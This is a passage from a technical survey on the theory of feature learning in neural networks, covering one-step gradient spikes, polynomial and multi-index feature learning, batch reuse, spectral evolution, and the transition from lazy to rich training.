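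The step can leave a visible trace in the weight matrix. The singular values of the initial random matrix fill a continuous range. Adding a rank-one matrix leaves this range almost unchanged but can push a single value above it, which researchers call a spike. In the limit, the spike appears when

ημ₁‖v‖ > (N/d)^(1/4).

With tanh units, N = 2d and the vector v from the ReLU example, this requires a learning rate above about 3.4. Below that threshold, the top singular vector has no overlap with β in the limit, and above it the overlap grows with the learning rate.

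In simulations, the conjugate kernel also acquired a spike, and its leading eigenvector aligned with the labels of fresh examples. The gradient step did not use these labels, so the alignment shows that the kernel improved, not just that it fit its training labels. Ba and colleagues prove a formula for the spike in the weights but only conjecture one for the spike in the kernel.

### A small step gives better features that are still linear

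If η stays constant as N grows, each hidden weight vector moves by about η/√N. With η = 1 and 10,000 units, this is about 1% of its length, similar to a lazy network. But all the units move along the same vector, so the largest singular value of the combined change is comparable to that of the initial weight matrix.

The linear part of the new conjugate kernel is proportional to

(N/d) x·x′ + η²μ₁²(v·x)(v·x′),

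apart from random terms unrelated to the target. The effect is similar to stretching the inputs along v before fitting a linear model. Since v points largely along β, ridge regression now penalizes the useful direction less than the others.

For odd activation functions, Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds after such a step, because the hidden weight vectors remain nearly orthogonal. The test error falls at every fixed ratio of n, d and N, even when no spike appears, but it can't fall below the error of the best linear predictor. The changed kernel suits the task better on new data, but the fitted predictor is still effectively linear in the inputs.

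The predicted errors matched simulations with 512 input dimensions and learning rates of 1, 2 and 4. With plenty of data, larger learning rates gave larger improvements. The benefit disappeared as the width grew relative to d. In the formula for the kernel, the first term then dominates the second, and wide random features already learn the linear part well. The equivalence also holds for any fixed number of small steps, although in one simulation it failed after about 30 steps.

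### The linear phase of early training

A network can also behave linearly because it has not trained for long, even if it has enough data to learn nonlinear functions. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied two-layer networks with NTK scaling, trained by gradient descent from an initial output of zero. They proved that early in training, such a network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model trained with the same learning rate. The result holds for any bounded labels.

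If only the hidden weights are trained, the linear model uses the raw inputs and a constant as features. If the output weights are trained too, it also needs a feature that depends on the length of the input vector. In high dimensions this length hardly varies, so the extra feature often makes little difference. But when Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on labels that depended on the length, the linear model approximated the network much less well without this feature.

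The proof for hidden-layer training requires the width and the number of examples to be at least about d^(1+α), where α is a small positive constant. The width can be far smaller than the number of examples, so the result covers many networks that the theorems on lazy training do not. At initialization, the network's kernel matrix differs from the linear model's by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about d^α times smaller than the linear model's largest eigenvalue. Gradient descent fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, so it learns the linear part of the target before this difference matters.

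The network stays close to the linear model for (d log d)/η steps, up to a constant factor. If the inputs vary by comparable amounts in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to get close to its best fit. The network may then learn nonlinear functions and leave the lazy regime.

Hu and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units on 20,000 examples, each with 50 input dimensions and a label from a smaller nonlinear network. For the first 1,000 steps, the network's loss was indistinguishable from the linear model's, and the two models' predictions on individual test examples agreed closely. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued.

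They also trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 192 numbers each. They split the test error into the part that linear functions of the input could remove and the remainder. Both networks tracked the linear model for about 1,000 steps and began to reduce the remainder only after that.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks begin by learning something even simpler, the best constant output, which ignores the input. The paper proves this for linear networks with bias terms and finds similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. The eigenvalues in Hu and colleagues' analysis may explain why. When the activation function has a nonzero average, the output weights give the kernel table an eigenvalue of order n, compared with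 about n/d for a linear direction.

After the small gradient step that Ba and colleagues study, training the output weights for longer would not help, because ridge regression already finds the best ones for its data and penalty. Getting below the error floor with the same number of samples requires different features.

### A large step can get past the floor

If η grows in proportion to √N, each hidden weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its initial length, as in the maximal-update parameterization. The weight vectors then share a large component along v, so they are no longer nearly orthogonal and the proof of Gaussian equivalence does not apply.

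The features can then represent nonlinear functions of β·x. With enough data, v points almost exactly along β. After the step, the input to a hidden unit is approximately κz + ξ, where z = β·x, the factor κ is proportional to the unit's output weight at initialization, and ξ comes from its random starting weights. If we average many units with nearly the same κ, the random part averages out and leaves

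h(z) = average of σ(κz + ξ) over a standard normal ξ.

This is a nonlinear function of the target's direction, and ridge regression can produce it by giving those units equal output weights. The initial output weights cover a range of values, so some units will have a suitable κ whatever the exact learning rate.

Let ρ be the smallest average squared difference between h(z) and the target g(z) over all choices of κ. For a bounded activation function, a suitable small ridge penalty and a large enough ratio n/d, Ba and colleagues prove that the test error is at most

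10ρ + C(√(ρd/n) + d/n),

where C is a constant. The refitted network therefore beats the floor if ρ is less than a tenth of it and n/d is large enough.

When σ and g are both the error function, averaging erf(κz + ξ) over ξ gives erf(κz/√3). Setting κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly, so ρ is zero and the error falls at least as fast as d/n. For each target, the table compares the linear floor with the value of ρ that Ba and colleagues calculated.

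| Activation function | Target | Linear floor | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf | erf | 0.040 | 0 |
| tanh | tanh | 0.027 | 0.0003 |
| softplus | softplus | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| ReLU | softplus | 0.022 | 0.09 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement over the floor for the first two pairs. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and the ReLU itself are both unbounded, so the theorem does not cover the last two pairs. Even if it did, their values of ρ would be too large to guarantee an improvement.

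Simulations showed the same contrast. Ba and colleagues used erf for both functions, set N = 2d, and varied the learning rate from order 1 to order √N. The largest steps took the error below the linear floor. When both functions were softplus, even the largest steps did not bring the error to zero.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so a large ρ does not prove that one step fails. It also leaves C and the required ratio n/d unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate how many examples a particular network needs. Ba and colleagues expect that learning good features usually takes more than one step, even for a single-index target.

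### How far these results apply

Using fresh data for the ridge regression makes the new features independent of the examples the regression fits, which greatly simplifies the analysis. It also doubles the number of examples, but the comparison with fixed kernels is still fair because the linear floor holds at every fixed ratio n/d. The procedure resembles pretraining a network on one dataset and refitting its last layer on another. Ordinary training uses the same examples to learn both the features and the output weights, and the theorems don't determine how much overfitting this reuse would cause.

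The assumption that inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction is more restrictive. The Fashion-MNIST results of Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a fixed kernel can beat a linear fit on images with far fewer examples than it would need on evenly spread inputs. The linear floor therefore does not limit what fixed kernels can learn from natural images.

Ba and colleagues point to a related result in which random features fit a nonlinear target after the inputs are shifted far along a few directions. A hidden unit depends on its weights and inputs only through wᵢ·x, so a strong direction in the data can have the same effect as a strong direction in the weights. A large gradient step can create such a direction in the weights when the inputs have none.

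## Larger steps and several steps: which nonlinear features appear

After one gradient step with a constant learning rate, a network is still effectively linear in its inputs. With a learning rate of order √N, it can achieve lower error than the best linear function of its inputs. As the learning rate increases between these two sizes, nonlinear features appear one at a time. With more steps, the network can also learn input directions that it misses in a single step.

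### Polynomial features appear one at a time

*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) keeps most of the setting of Ba and colleagues but lets the learning rate η grow as n^α, where n is the number of examples in the gradient step. The small step corresponds to α = 0 and the large step to α = 1/2.

The gradient step adds about ημ₁aᵢ(v·x) to the input of hidden unit i, where v is the estimate of the target's direction. Expanding the activation function in powers of this shift gives each unit the additional terms

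c_k (ημ₁aᵢ)^k (v·x)^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where c_k is the average k-th derivative of the activation function divided by k!. Each term is small, but it follows the same pattern across all units and examples, so it can still stand out from the random activations.

Suppose n and N are both one million and α = 0.3, so η is about 63. Ignoring constants, the shift is about 63/1,000 = 0.063. In the table of hidden activations, with one row per example and one column per unit, a shared pattern of this size has a singular value of about 0.063 × 1,000,000 = 63,000. The largest singular value of the initial activations is about 1,000. The quadratic pattern has entries of about 0.004 and a singular value of about 4,000, so it can also be distinguished from the random activations. The cubic pattern has a singular value of only about 250, which is too small to distinguish.

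In general, the k-th spike appears once α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k). The table gives the resulting ranges, again ignoring constants.

| Range of α | Spikes | Highest polynomial feature | Learning rate for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | linear | 1 to 32 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | quadratic | 32 to 100 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | cubic | 100 to 178 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 4 | degree four | 178 to 251 |

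The number of spikes keeps growing as α approaches 1/2. A feature also appears only if its coefficient c_k is nonzero. For an odd activation function such as tanh, c₂ is zero, so the quadratic spike is missing.

With one spike, the reduction in test error comes from the linear part of the target, and the fitted predictor is still effectively linear. With two spikes, Moniri and colleagues find a further reduction proportional to g₁⁴g₂², where g₁ and g₂ measure the linear and quadratic parts of the target. The factor g₁⁴ appears because the network builds the quadratic feature along v, which it can learn only through the linear part. If g₁ is zero, the step does not reduce the test error. In the limit, the test error is constant within each range of α and jumps at the thresholds.

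An experiment to test this used 1,000 examples, 500 hidden units and two targets with the same linear part and the same total label variance. The remaining variance came from noise in one target and from a quadratic function in the other. Errors fell for both as η rose to about n^(1/4), which is 5.6 here. Beyond that the errors separated, because the network began to learn the quadratic part. The thresholds are so close together that they are hard to see at realistic sizes, and the proofs suggest that the errors can converge slowly to their limits.

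### The error after a large step

At α = 1/2, all the powers matter, so a finite number of spikes no longer describes the features. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) model the trained hidden weights as a random matrix plus one rank-one term in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. They assume an odd activation function and equal initial output weights.

Let κ be the component of the input along the spike direction v. For predicting the test error, they replace the activation of unit i with

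μ₀(κ) + μ₁(κ)wᵢ·x + μ₂(κ)ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is independent noise. This has the same form as ordinary Gaussian equivalence, except that the three coefficients now depend on κ. The features are therefore nonlinear along one direction and, once κ is fixed, linear along all the others.

Their formula for the test error requires solving a set of equations for a few averages, such as the size of the fitted output weights. Apart from the sample sizes, the width, the ridge penalty and the two activation functions, the error depends mainly on the spike's strength and its alignment with the target. The strength is proportional to the learning rate. The alignment is g₁/‖v‖, the overlap between the directions of v and β, and it rises with the number n₀ of examples in the gradient step. For a target equal to the sign of β·x, g₁ is about 0.80, and the alignment is 0.62 with n₀ = d, 0.85 with 4d and 0.95 with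 16d.

Cui and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of two-layer tanh networks on 2,000-dimensional inputs. For a sine target, the best linear predictor has an error of 0.064. Without the gradient step, the network's error stayed well above 0.064. After the step, the error could fall below that level, and using more examples in the step lowered it further. In separate tests, even a weak spike (strength 0.2) gave noticeably lower errors than untrained features. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but the predicted curves closely matched the simulations.

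Even with a strong and perfectly aligned spike, the network cannot learn every function of β·x. If the initial output weights are equal, the final predictor can combine only two functions of κ, namely μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ), so its error is at least that of the best such combination. Varied initial output weights, as in the network of Ba and colleagues, make more functions available.

### When the new features do not help

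A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it cannot learn nonlinear functions of its input. It can still change its kernel, which makes it a simple setting for asking when the change is useful. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what one gradient step does to each hidden layer in the infinite-width limit under a mean-field parameterization. The kernel table of layer ℓ changes from K to

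K + (η²D_ℓ/n²) K y yᵀ K, with D_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The added term is a single spike aligned with the labels. Since D_ℓ is 1 for the first layer and 385 for the tenth, the same step changes deeper layers much more.

They then fit kernel ridge regression to the same examples. The new predictor is the old one multiplied by a constant c ≥ 1. For one training example with y = 1 and K = 1, a ridge penalty of 1 gives a prediction of 1/2 at the training input. If the step raises K to 2, the prediction becomes 2/3, so c = 4/3. Without a penalty, both kernels fit the example exactly, so c = 1.

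The step therefore partly reverses the shrinkage caused by the penalty. With a small penalty, the step lowers the error of the average prediction but makes predictions vary more between training sets. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty beats the initial kernel with its best penalty, which equals the noise variance. At that penalty, the new features increase the error.

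Ba and colleagues found that even a small step helps on such inputs, but they fitted the output weights to fresh examples, so the gradient step supplied information that the ridge regression did not have. Bhandarkar and Hanin use the same examples for the gradient step and the output weights. Their network is also infinitely wide, and Ba and colleagues found that the benefit of a small step disappeared as width increased.

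Learned features can help when the inputs have a strong direction related to the target. Suppose one direction has variance 1 + γ and every other direction has variance 1. Let ρ be the overlap between the strong direction and the target, σ² the noise variance and ψ = n/d, which is below 1. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the one-step kernel can beat every choice of penalty for the initial kernel if

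(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

For ψ = 0.2 and γ = 10, this range runs from about 0.13 to 0.48. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may also be an advantage outside the range. If the strong direction is unrelated to the target, the result is the same as for evenly spread inputs, and the initial kernel with its best penalty performs better.

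### Which directions one step can find

The targets so far have depended on a single direction, whereas a multi-index target depends on several. An example is z₁ + z₁z₂, where each z is the component of the input along a different direction. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) proves that one step on about d examples can find only one direction, given by the linear part of the target.

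For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the step finds z₁. This is enough to also learn the product, because z₁z₂ is linear in z₂ once z₁ is fixed. In simulations with 256 input dimensions, the test error fell well below that of random features. For z₁ + z₂z₃, the step also finds z₁, but this does not help with learning z₂z₃, and the test error did not improve.

One step needs more data if the target has no linear part. Dandi and colleagues split the target into uncorrelated polynomial parts and define the leap index ℓ as the lowest degree present. They prove that one step needs about d^ℓ examples to find any of the target's directions. The exponent comes from comparing the signal in the gradient with the noise. A random hidden unit has an overlap of about 1/√d with a target direction, so the useful part of its gradient has size d^(−(ℓ−1)/2). With n examples, the sampling noise in the gradient has size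 √(d/n), which equals the signal when n = d^ℓ.

For ℓ = 2, this is still a large improvement over a fixed kernel on high-degree targets. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) study polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions. They first subtract the mean and the linear part from the labels. The average gradient of a hidden unit with weights w then points approximately along Hw, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. Since H is zero outside the target's directions, the step discards most of the irrelevant part of w. Weight decay in the same step removes the unit's initial weights, leaving only the gradient. They then redraw the units' biases and train the output weights.

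This procedure needs about d²r + dr^p examples, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on H. For the target z₁²z₂² in 1,000 dimensions, where p = 4 and r = 2, that is about 2 million examples. A fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of d⁴, or a trillion, to learn the whole target. With fewer, it misses the degree-four part, which accounts for half of the target's variance.

The learned features also help with other targets that depend on the same r directions. Damian and colleagues prove that after the gradient step, retraining only the output weights on a new degree-p polynomial of those directions takes about r^p examples, whatever the input dimension. The retrained model is linear in its parameters, but its fixed features now bias it toward functions of those directions.

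### Later steps on fresh data

Several steps can find more directions with only about d examples per step. Dandi and colleagues proved this in 2023 for polynomial targets and activation functions, with a fresh batch at each step. In this process, which researchers call a staircase, the hidden weights first pick up some directions, and the next step then finds any direction along which the target has a linear part when the known directions are held fixed.

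For example, let u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² then becomes √2u + 2uv. Its linear part points along u, so the first step finds u. For any fixed u, the remaining term is linear in v, so the second step finds v.

With one sign changed, the target no longer has the staircase structure. The new target, z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂², equals √2u + u² + v², which depends on v only through v². For any fixed u, the contributions from positive and negative values of v cancel, so the network cannot learn the v direction in any finite number of steps with batches of about d examples.

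### Reusing the same batch

Ordinary training reuses each example many times, and this changes which functions are hard to learn. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that two steps on one batch of about d examples can find directions that one-pass training on batches of the same size does not find in any fixed number of steps.

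When the first step uses example j, it moves the weights partly along xⱼ. This changes the hidden unit's input on that example by an amount proportional to yⱼ‖xⱼ‖²/d, which is of order 1 because ‖xⱼ‖² is close to d. The slope of the activation function on example j therefore depends on yⱼ by the second step. The second gradient multiplies this slope by the label, so it contains powers of yⱼ, such as yⱼ² and yⱼ³. These powers may be correlated with directions that are uncorrelated with yⱼ.

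The target y = z³ − 3z has zero correlation with z, so a single step on about d examples doesn't align the weights with the target direction. But the average of y³z is 324, so a gradient containing y³ points along that direction. Dandi and colleagues call this "hidden progress" because the first step prepares the second without yet producing alignment.

In simulations with 5,000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples, reusing the batch gave a clear overlap with this target's direction after two steps, while training on a fresh batch at each step gave none. The table compares how many examples different methods need for the same target, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures for one-pass training come from earlier results cited by Dandi and colleagues.

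| Method | Examples needed | For d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 125 billion |
| One gradient step | d³ | 125 billion |
| One-pass training, one example at a time | d² | 25 million |
| One-pass training with a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 350,000 |
| Two steps on the same batch | d | 5,000 |

The last three rows refer to finding the direction. Once the weights overlap with it, learning the function takes only about d more examples.

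This result also limits what we can conclude from a lower bound by Damian and colleagues, who argued heuristically that gradient descent needs at least d^(p/2) examples to learn some degree-p polynomials of a single direction. Their bound covers algorithms that use the labels only through averages of y times a function of x. Gradient descent on a reused batch also uses higher powers of y, so the bound does not apply to it.

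Some directions stay hard to find even when the batch is reused. If the target is even in z, every function of the label is also even in z and so has zero correlation with z. In the same simulations, neither method found the direction of an even polynomial of degree four. The product z₁z₂z₃ is also hard, because flipping the signs of any two factors leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label is correlated with any single factor.

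### How longer training finds a hard direction

Longer training on about d examples may find a direction that no fixed number of steps can find. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies this for two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units, trained on the same examples at every step. The network first learns the easy directions, after which the gradient is small and further progress depends on the curvature of the training loss. If n/d is above a threshold, the loss curves downward along the hard direction, so gradient descent amplifies the weights' small random overlap with that direction.

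In 10,000 dimensions, this initial overlap is about 0.01. If each step increased it by 10%, it would approach 1 after about 48 steps. The required number of steps grows with the logarithm of the dimension d, so results for a fixed number of steps miss this effect.

Montanari and Wang calculate the threshold for a network with one hidden unit learning the target z². They predict that the network needs about 6 examples per input dimension, and simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions agreed well with this prediction. The best known algorithm for this target needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d² examples in d dimensions. For d = 4,000, that is roughly 16 million examples, compared with about 24,000 for the network.

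The same mechanism can produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later the hidden unit aligned with the target, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay is longer just above the threshold because the downward curvature is weak there.

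Montanari and Wang prove when the downward curvature appears. A heuristic argument and the simulations support, but do not prove, the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows this curvature and learns the direction. The optimal thresholds used for comparison come from specialized methods. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) notes that such methods depend on the special structure of multi-index models, unlike the general-purpose training of a standard network.

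### Spikes and heavy tails after full training

The one-step theory predicts that the range of singular values stays unchanged, apart from a few added spikes. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, looked for this pattern after training both layers of a network to convergence. They used NTK scaling, 2,000 examples, 1,000 input dimensions and 1,500 hidden units. The target was a single-index function plus a small term that depended on the length of the input vector. They compared the trained network with the linearized network, fitted exactly to the training data.

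| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectra after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | unchanged bulk |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | unchanged bulk |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | bulk plus one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |
| Linearized network | – | 0.319 | – |

At small learning rates, the spectra of the weights, the conjugate kernel and the empirical tangent kernel kept their initial shape, and the network did worse than the benchmark. At a large learning rate, an outlier appeared in each spectrum. The corresponding direction in the weights lined up with the target direction, and the leading eigenvectors of the kernels lined up with the labels. As Wang and colleagues gradually increased the learning rate, the outliers and the alignment appeared together above a threshold.

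They also prove that, for sufficiently wide networks trained by gradient descent on the hidden layer, the bulk of each spectrum stays the same throughout training. A single outlier does not change the bulk, so an unchanged bulk does not prove that the network trained lazily.

Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, moved many singular values out of the bulk and gave the lowest error. But a heavy-tailed weight spectrum alone does not mean that a network has learned useful features. In another experiment, a network with such a spectrum had a test error of 1.475, which is worse than predicting a constant. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the weights align with the target. On a target with five directions, the top 100 directions of the weights overlapped with the target's directions much more when the network was trained with Adam than with the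 other methods.

A small convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Gradient descent left the bulk of the tangent kernel's spectrum unchanged and reached 79% test accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent produced a heavier tail and reached 84%, while Adam produced a still heavier tail and reached 86.4%. No new outliers appeared, because the kernel already had some before training. So for networks trained on natural images, counting outliers is a poor test of feature learning unless we also compare them with the initial spectrum and check their alignment with the task.

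## What full training adds to the bias

Among the functions that fit its training data perfectly, a lazy network learns the one with the smallest norm in its initial kernel. If the features keep changing throughout training, the network may learn a different one of these functions.

### From small coefficients to few coefficients

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the change exactly for a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights:

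f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Every weight starts at the same value s, so the output starts at zero. The network is always linear in its inputs but not in its parameters, so lazy and rich training can differ only in which linear function they learn.

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. With one training example x, the coefficients are

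βᵢ = 2s² sinh(νxᵢ),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and ν is a number that changes during training until the network fits the label. With more examples, a weighted sum of the training inputs replaces νx. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimizes

Σ s² q(βᵢ/s²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large s gives the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|. As s goes to zero, the penalty becomes proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours fits with few nonzero coefficients.

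Suppose the only observation has input (2, 1) and label 2, so every perfect fit satisfies 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. Among these fits, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares and (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values. The table shows what the formula gives between these limits. The tangent kernel of this network is Σ 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢx′ᵢ, and the table's last two columns show how much each coordinate's term in the kernel grows during training.

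| Starting weight s | Learned (β₁, β₂) | Kernel growth, first coordinate | Kernel growth, second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 48 times | 4.9 times |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 4,975 times | 50 times |

With s = 1, training is nearly lazy. With s = 0.01, u₁ has to grow about a hundredfold to fit the label. The first input is twice as large as the second, so u₁ grows at twice the exponential rate of u₂. In the same time, u₂ therefore grows only tenfold.

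When several coordinates are useful, a network with small starting weights learns them one after another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes this as a cycle in which the loss stays on a plateau while inactive units slowly turn towards useful directions, then drops when one of these units becomes large enough to affect the output. The paper proves that this description is exact for diagonal linear networks as the starting weights go to zero. It also predicts that a two-layer network with a quadratic activation, trained on modular addition, learns Fourier features (waves of different frequencies) in order from largest coefficient to smallest.

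The relative sizes of the starting weights affect the two limits differently. If the second coordinate's weights start twice as large as the first's, lazy training minimizes β₁² + β₂²/4 and learns (0.5, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.4). In the limit of small starting weights, training still learns (1, 0).

The bias towards few coefficients helps when the target is sparse. If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero, minimizing the sum of absolute values takes about r log d examples, while minimizing the sum of squares takes about d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, that is roughly 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constants. If the true coefficients are all of similar size, this bias has no such advantage.

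Training also takes longer to get going as s shrinks, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes. Woodworth and colleagues show that on some problems s may have to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse limit, while a moderately large s is enough to get close to the lazy limit. With three or more layers, the limits stay the same but s no longer has to be exponentially small. In sparse regression, s had to be tiny when there were barely enough examples, but slightly more data allowed a much larger s.

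A similar change of bias appears in matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a matrix. Woodworth and colleagues generated 10-by-10 matrices of rank one, trained a model of the form UVᵀ on 60 of the 100 entries, and varied the starting scale and the width of U and V. In the lazy regime, the model fitted the training entries and left the others at their random starting values. In the rich regime, it found a matrix with nearly the smallest possible sum of singular values, a bias that favours low rank. The transition occurred where the width times the variance of the starting weights was about 1, so a wider model needs smaller starting weights to leave the lazy regime.

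### The same change in nonlinear networks

Exact formulas are not available for most nonlinear networks, but experiments show similar behaviour. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units to fit a few data points with one-dimensional inputs. With small starting weights, the learned function joined the points with straight segments. With large starting weights, it was a smooth curve resembling a cubic spline, and its shape depended on the relative scale of the two layers.

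On MNIST, a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of about 1.4% when its starting weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times the standard size. Training only the output layer gave an error of 2.7%. Woodworth and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each scale, and every fully trained network classified all its training images correctly. Poor fitting therefore cannot explain the difference, although it explained part of the gap in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues. The standard starting scale was close to the edge of the lazy regime, and networks at that scale still generalized well and avoided the slow start that comes with very small weights.

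Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks to classify pairs of angles, with each angle given as its cosine and sine. The correct label was 1 if exactly one of the angles lay between 0 and 180 degrees, and 0 otherwise. To test generalization, they left a square region of angle pairs out of the training data. Networks with small starting weights classified this region correctly, while networks with large starting weights did not.

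The label depends only on the signs of the two sines. After rich training, the weights on the cosines were close to zero. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same sine, so a network that ignores the cosines gives them the same output and can classify one after training on the other. The lazy network kept nearly random projections of all four inputs, so its output layer still received different values for 60 and 120 degrees.

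Brandon and colleagues also measured the geometry of the hidden activations. Over all pairs of angles, these activations form a surface in the space of hidden units. In the rich networks, this surface occupied few dimensions and folded sharply near the centres of the classes, where changing an angle slightly in either direction moved the activations the same way. In a small trained network, the surface was stretched near the class boundaries and compressed elsewhere. In the lazy networks, the surface occupied more dimensions and was mostly flat, with small random bumps.

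This is a clear example of a useful bias, but Brandon and colleagues chose a task in which half the inputs are irrelevant everywhere. If the labels in the missing region had depended on the cosines, the rich network could not have learned this from its training data, and it would have discarded the information needed to predict those labels.

### Silent alignment: learning a kernel before fitting the labels

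No fixed kernel can reproduce the sparse bias, because a squared kernel norm is quadratic in the coefficients and the square of a sum of absolute values is not. But a kernel that depends on the data can come close. In the diagonal network with s = 0.01, kernel regression gives (0.8, 0.4) with the initial kernel and (0.9975, 0.005) with the final kernel, which is close to the network's solution of (0.995, 0.010).

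Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, identified conditions under which a richly trained network performs kernel regression with its after-kernel, the empirical tangent kernel computed from the trained weights. In the process they call silent alignment, the kernel aligns with the task while it is still very small, before the loss has noticeably fallen, and then grows without changing shape.

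During this growth, the kernel is a fixed table K multiplied by an increasing number g(t), so the training equation is

df/dt = −g(t)K(f − y).

The factor g(t) changes the speed of training but not its result. If the output was close to zero when the kernel's shape settled, the final prediction is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, with k(x) and K taken from the after-kernel. The final predictor is a weighted sum of fixed features learned in the first phase, even though the network was not linear in its parameters over training as a whole.

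Atanasov and colleagues derive the two phases for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a·Wx, whose target is β·x with β of length 1. They assume whitened inputs, meaning that the data vary equally in every direction. If the weights start at a small scale s, the output is negligible at first, and the weights follow

da/dt ≈ Wβ and dW/dt ≈ aβᵀ.

Both layers therefore grow exponentially along β. After a time of about 1, whatever the value of s, the kernel takes the form x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′), which weights the target direction twice as heavily as any other. The loss falls only after a time of about log(1/s²), which is roughly 9 for s = 0.01. In a linear network with L layers, the final kernel weights the target direction L times as heavily as any other. When L is 3 or more, the theoretical separation between alignment and the fall in loss is less clear, but alignment still came first in simulations.

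In this linear case, regression with the kernel from any point in training would give the same predictor, so the alignment does not improve the solution for the task, though it can affect how the learned kernel transfers to related tasks. In nonlinear networks, the choice of kernel does affect the predictor. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at around time 50, while the loss and the kernel's size began to change only at around time 300. Regression with the after-kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs on test images, unlike regression with the initial kernel.

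Whitening matters because ordinary images vary much more in some directions than in others. On such data, a linear network's kernel first aligns with a mixture of the target direction and the high-variance directions, then turns again while the loss is falling. In ReLU networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the after-kernel matched the network less closely the further the data were from white, though it still matched much better than the initial kernel. Silent alignment therefore describes networks trained on unprocessed images only approximately.

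### Easy examples come first

Feature learning also changes the order in which a network fits its examples. A lazy network fits patterns with large kernel eigenvalues first. When the kernel adapts, it can grow along the patterns the network is already learning, so the network fits them even faster relative to the others.

In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) compared the two regimes by training two copies of ResNet18, a standard residual network, on CIFAR-10. Both copies started from the same weights, but one was trained normally and the other with an output scale of 100. The scaled copy stayed lazy throughout, with nearly all of its ReLU units remaining active on the same inputs. Because the normal copy trained faster overall, they compared the two at equal training loss instead of equal time.

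An image counted as easier the more often other models classified it correctly when it was left out of their training data. Both copies of the network learned the easy images first, but the gap between easy and difficult images was wider with feature learning.

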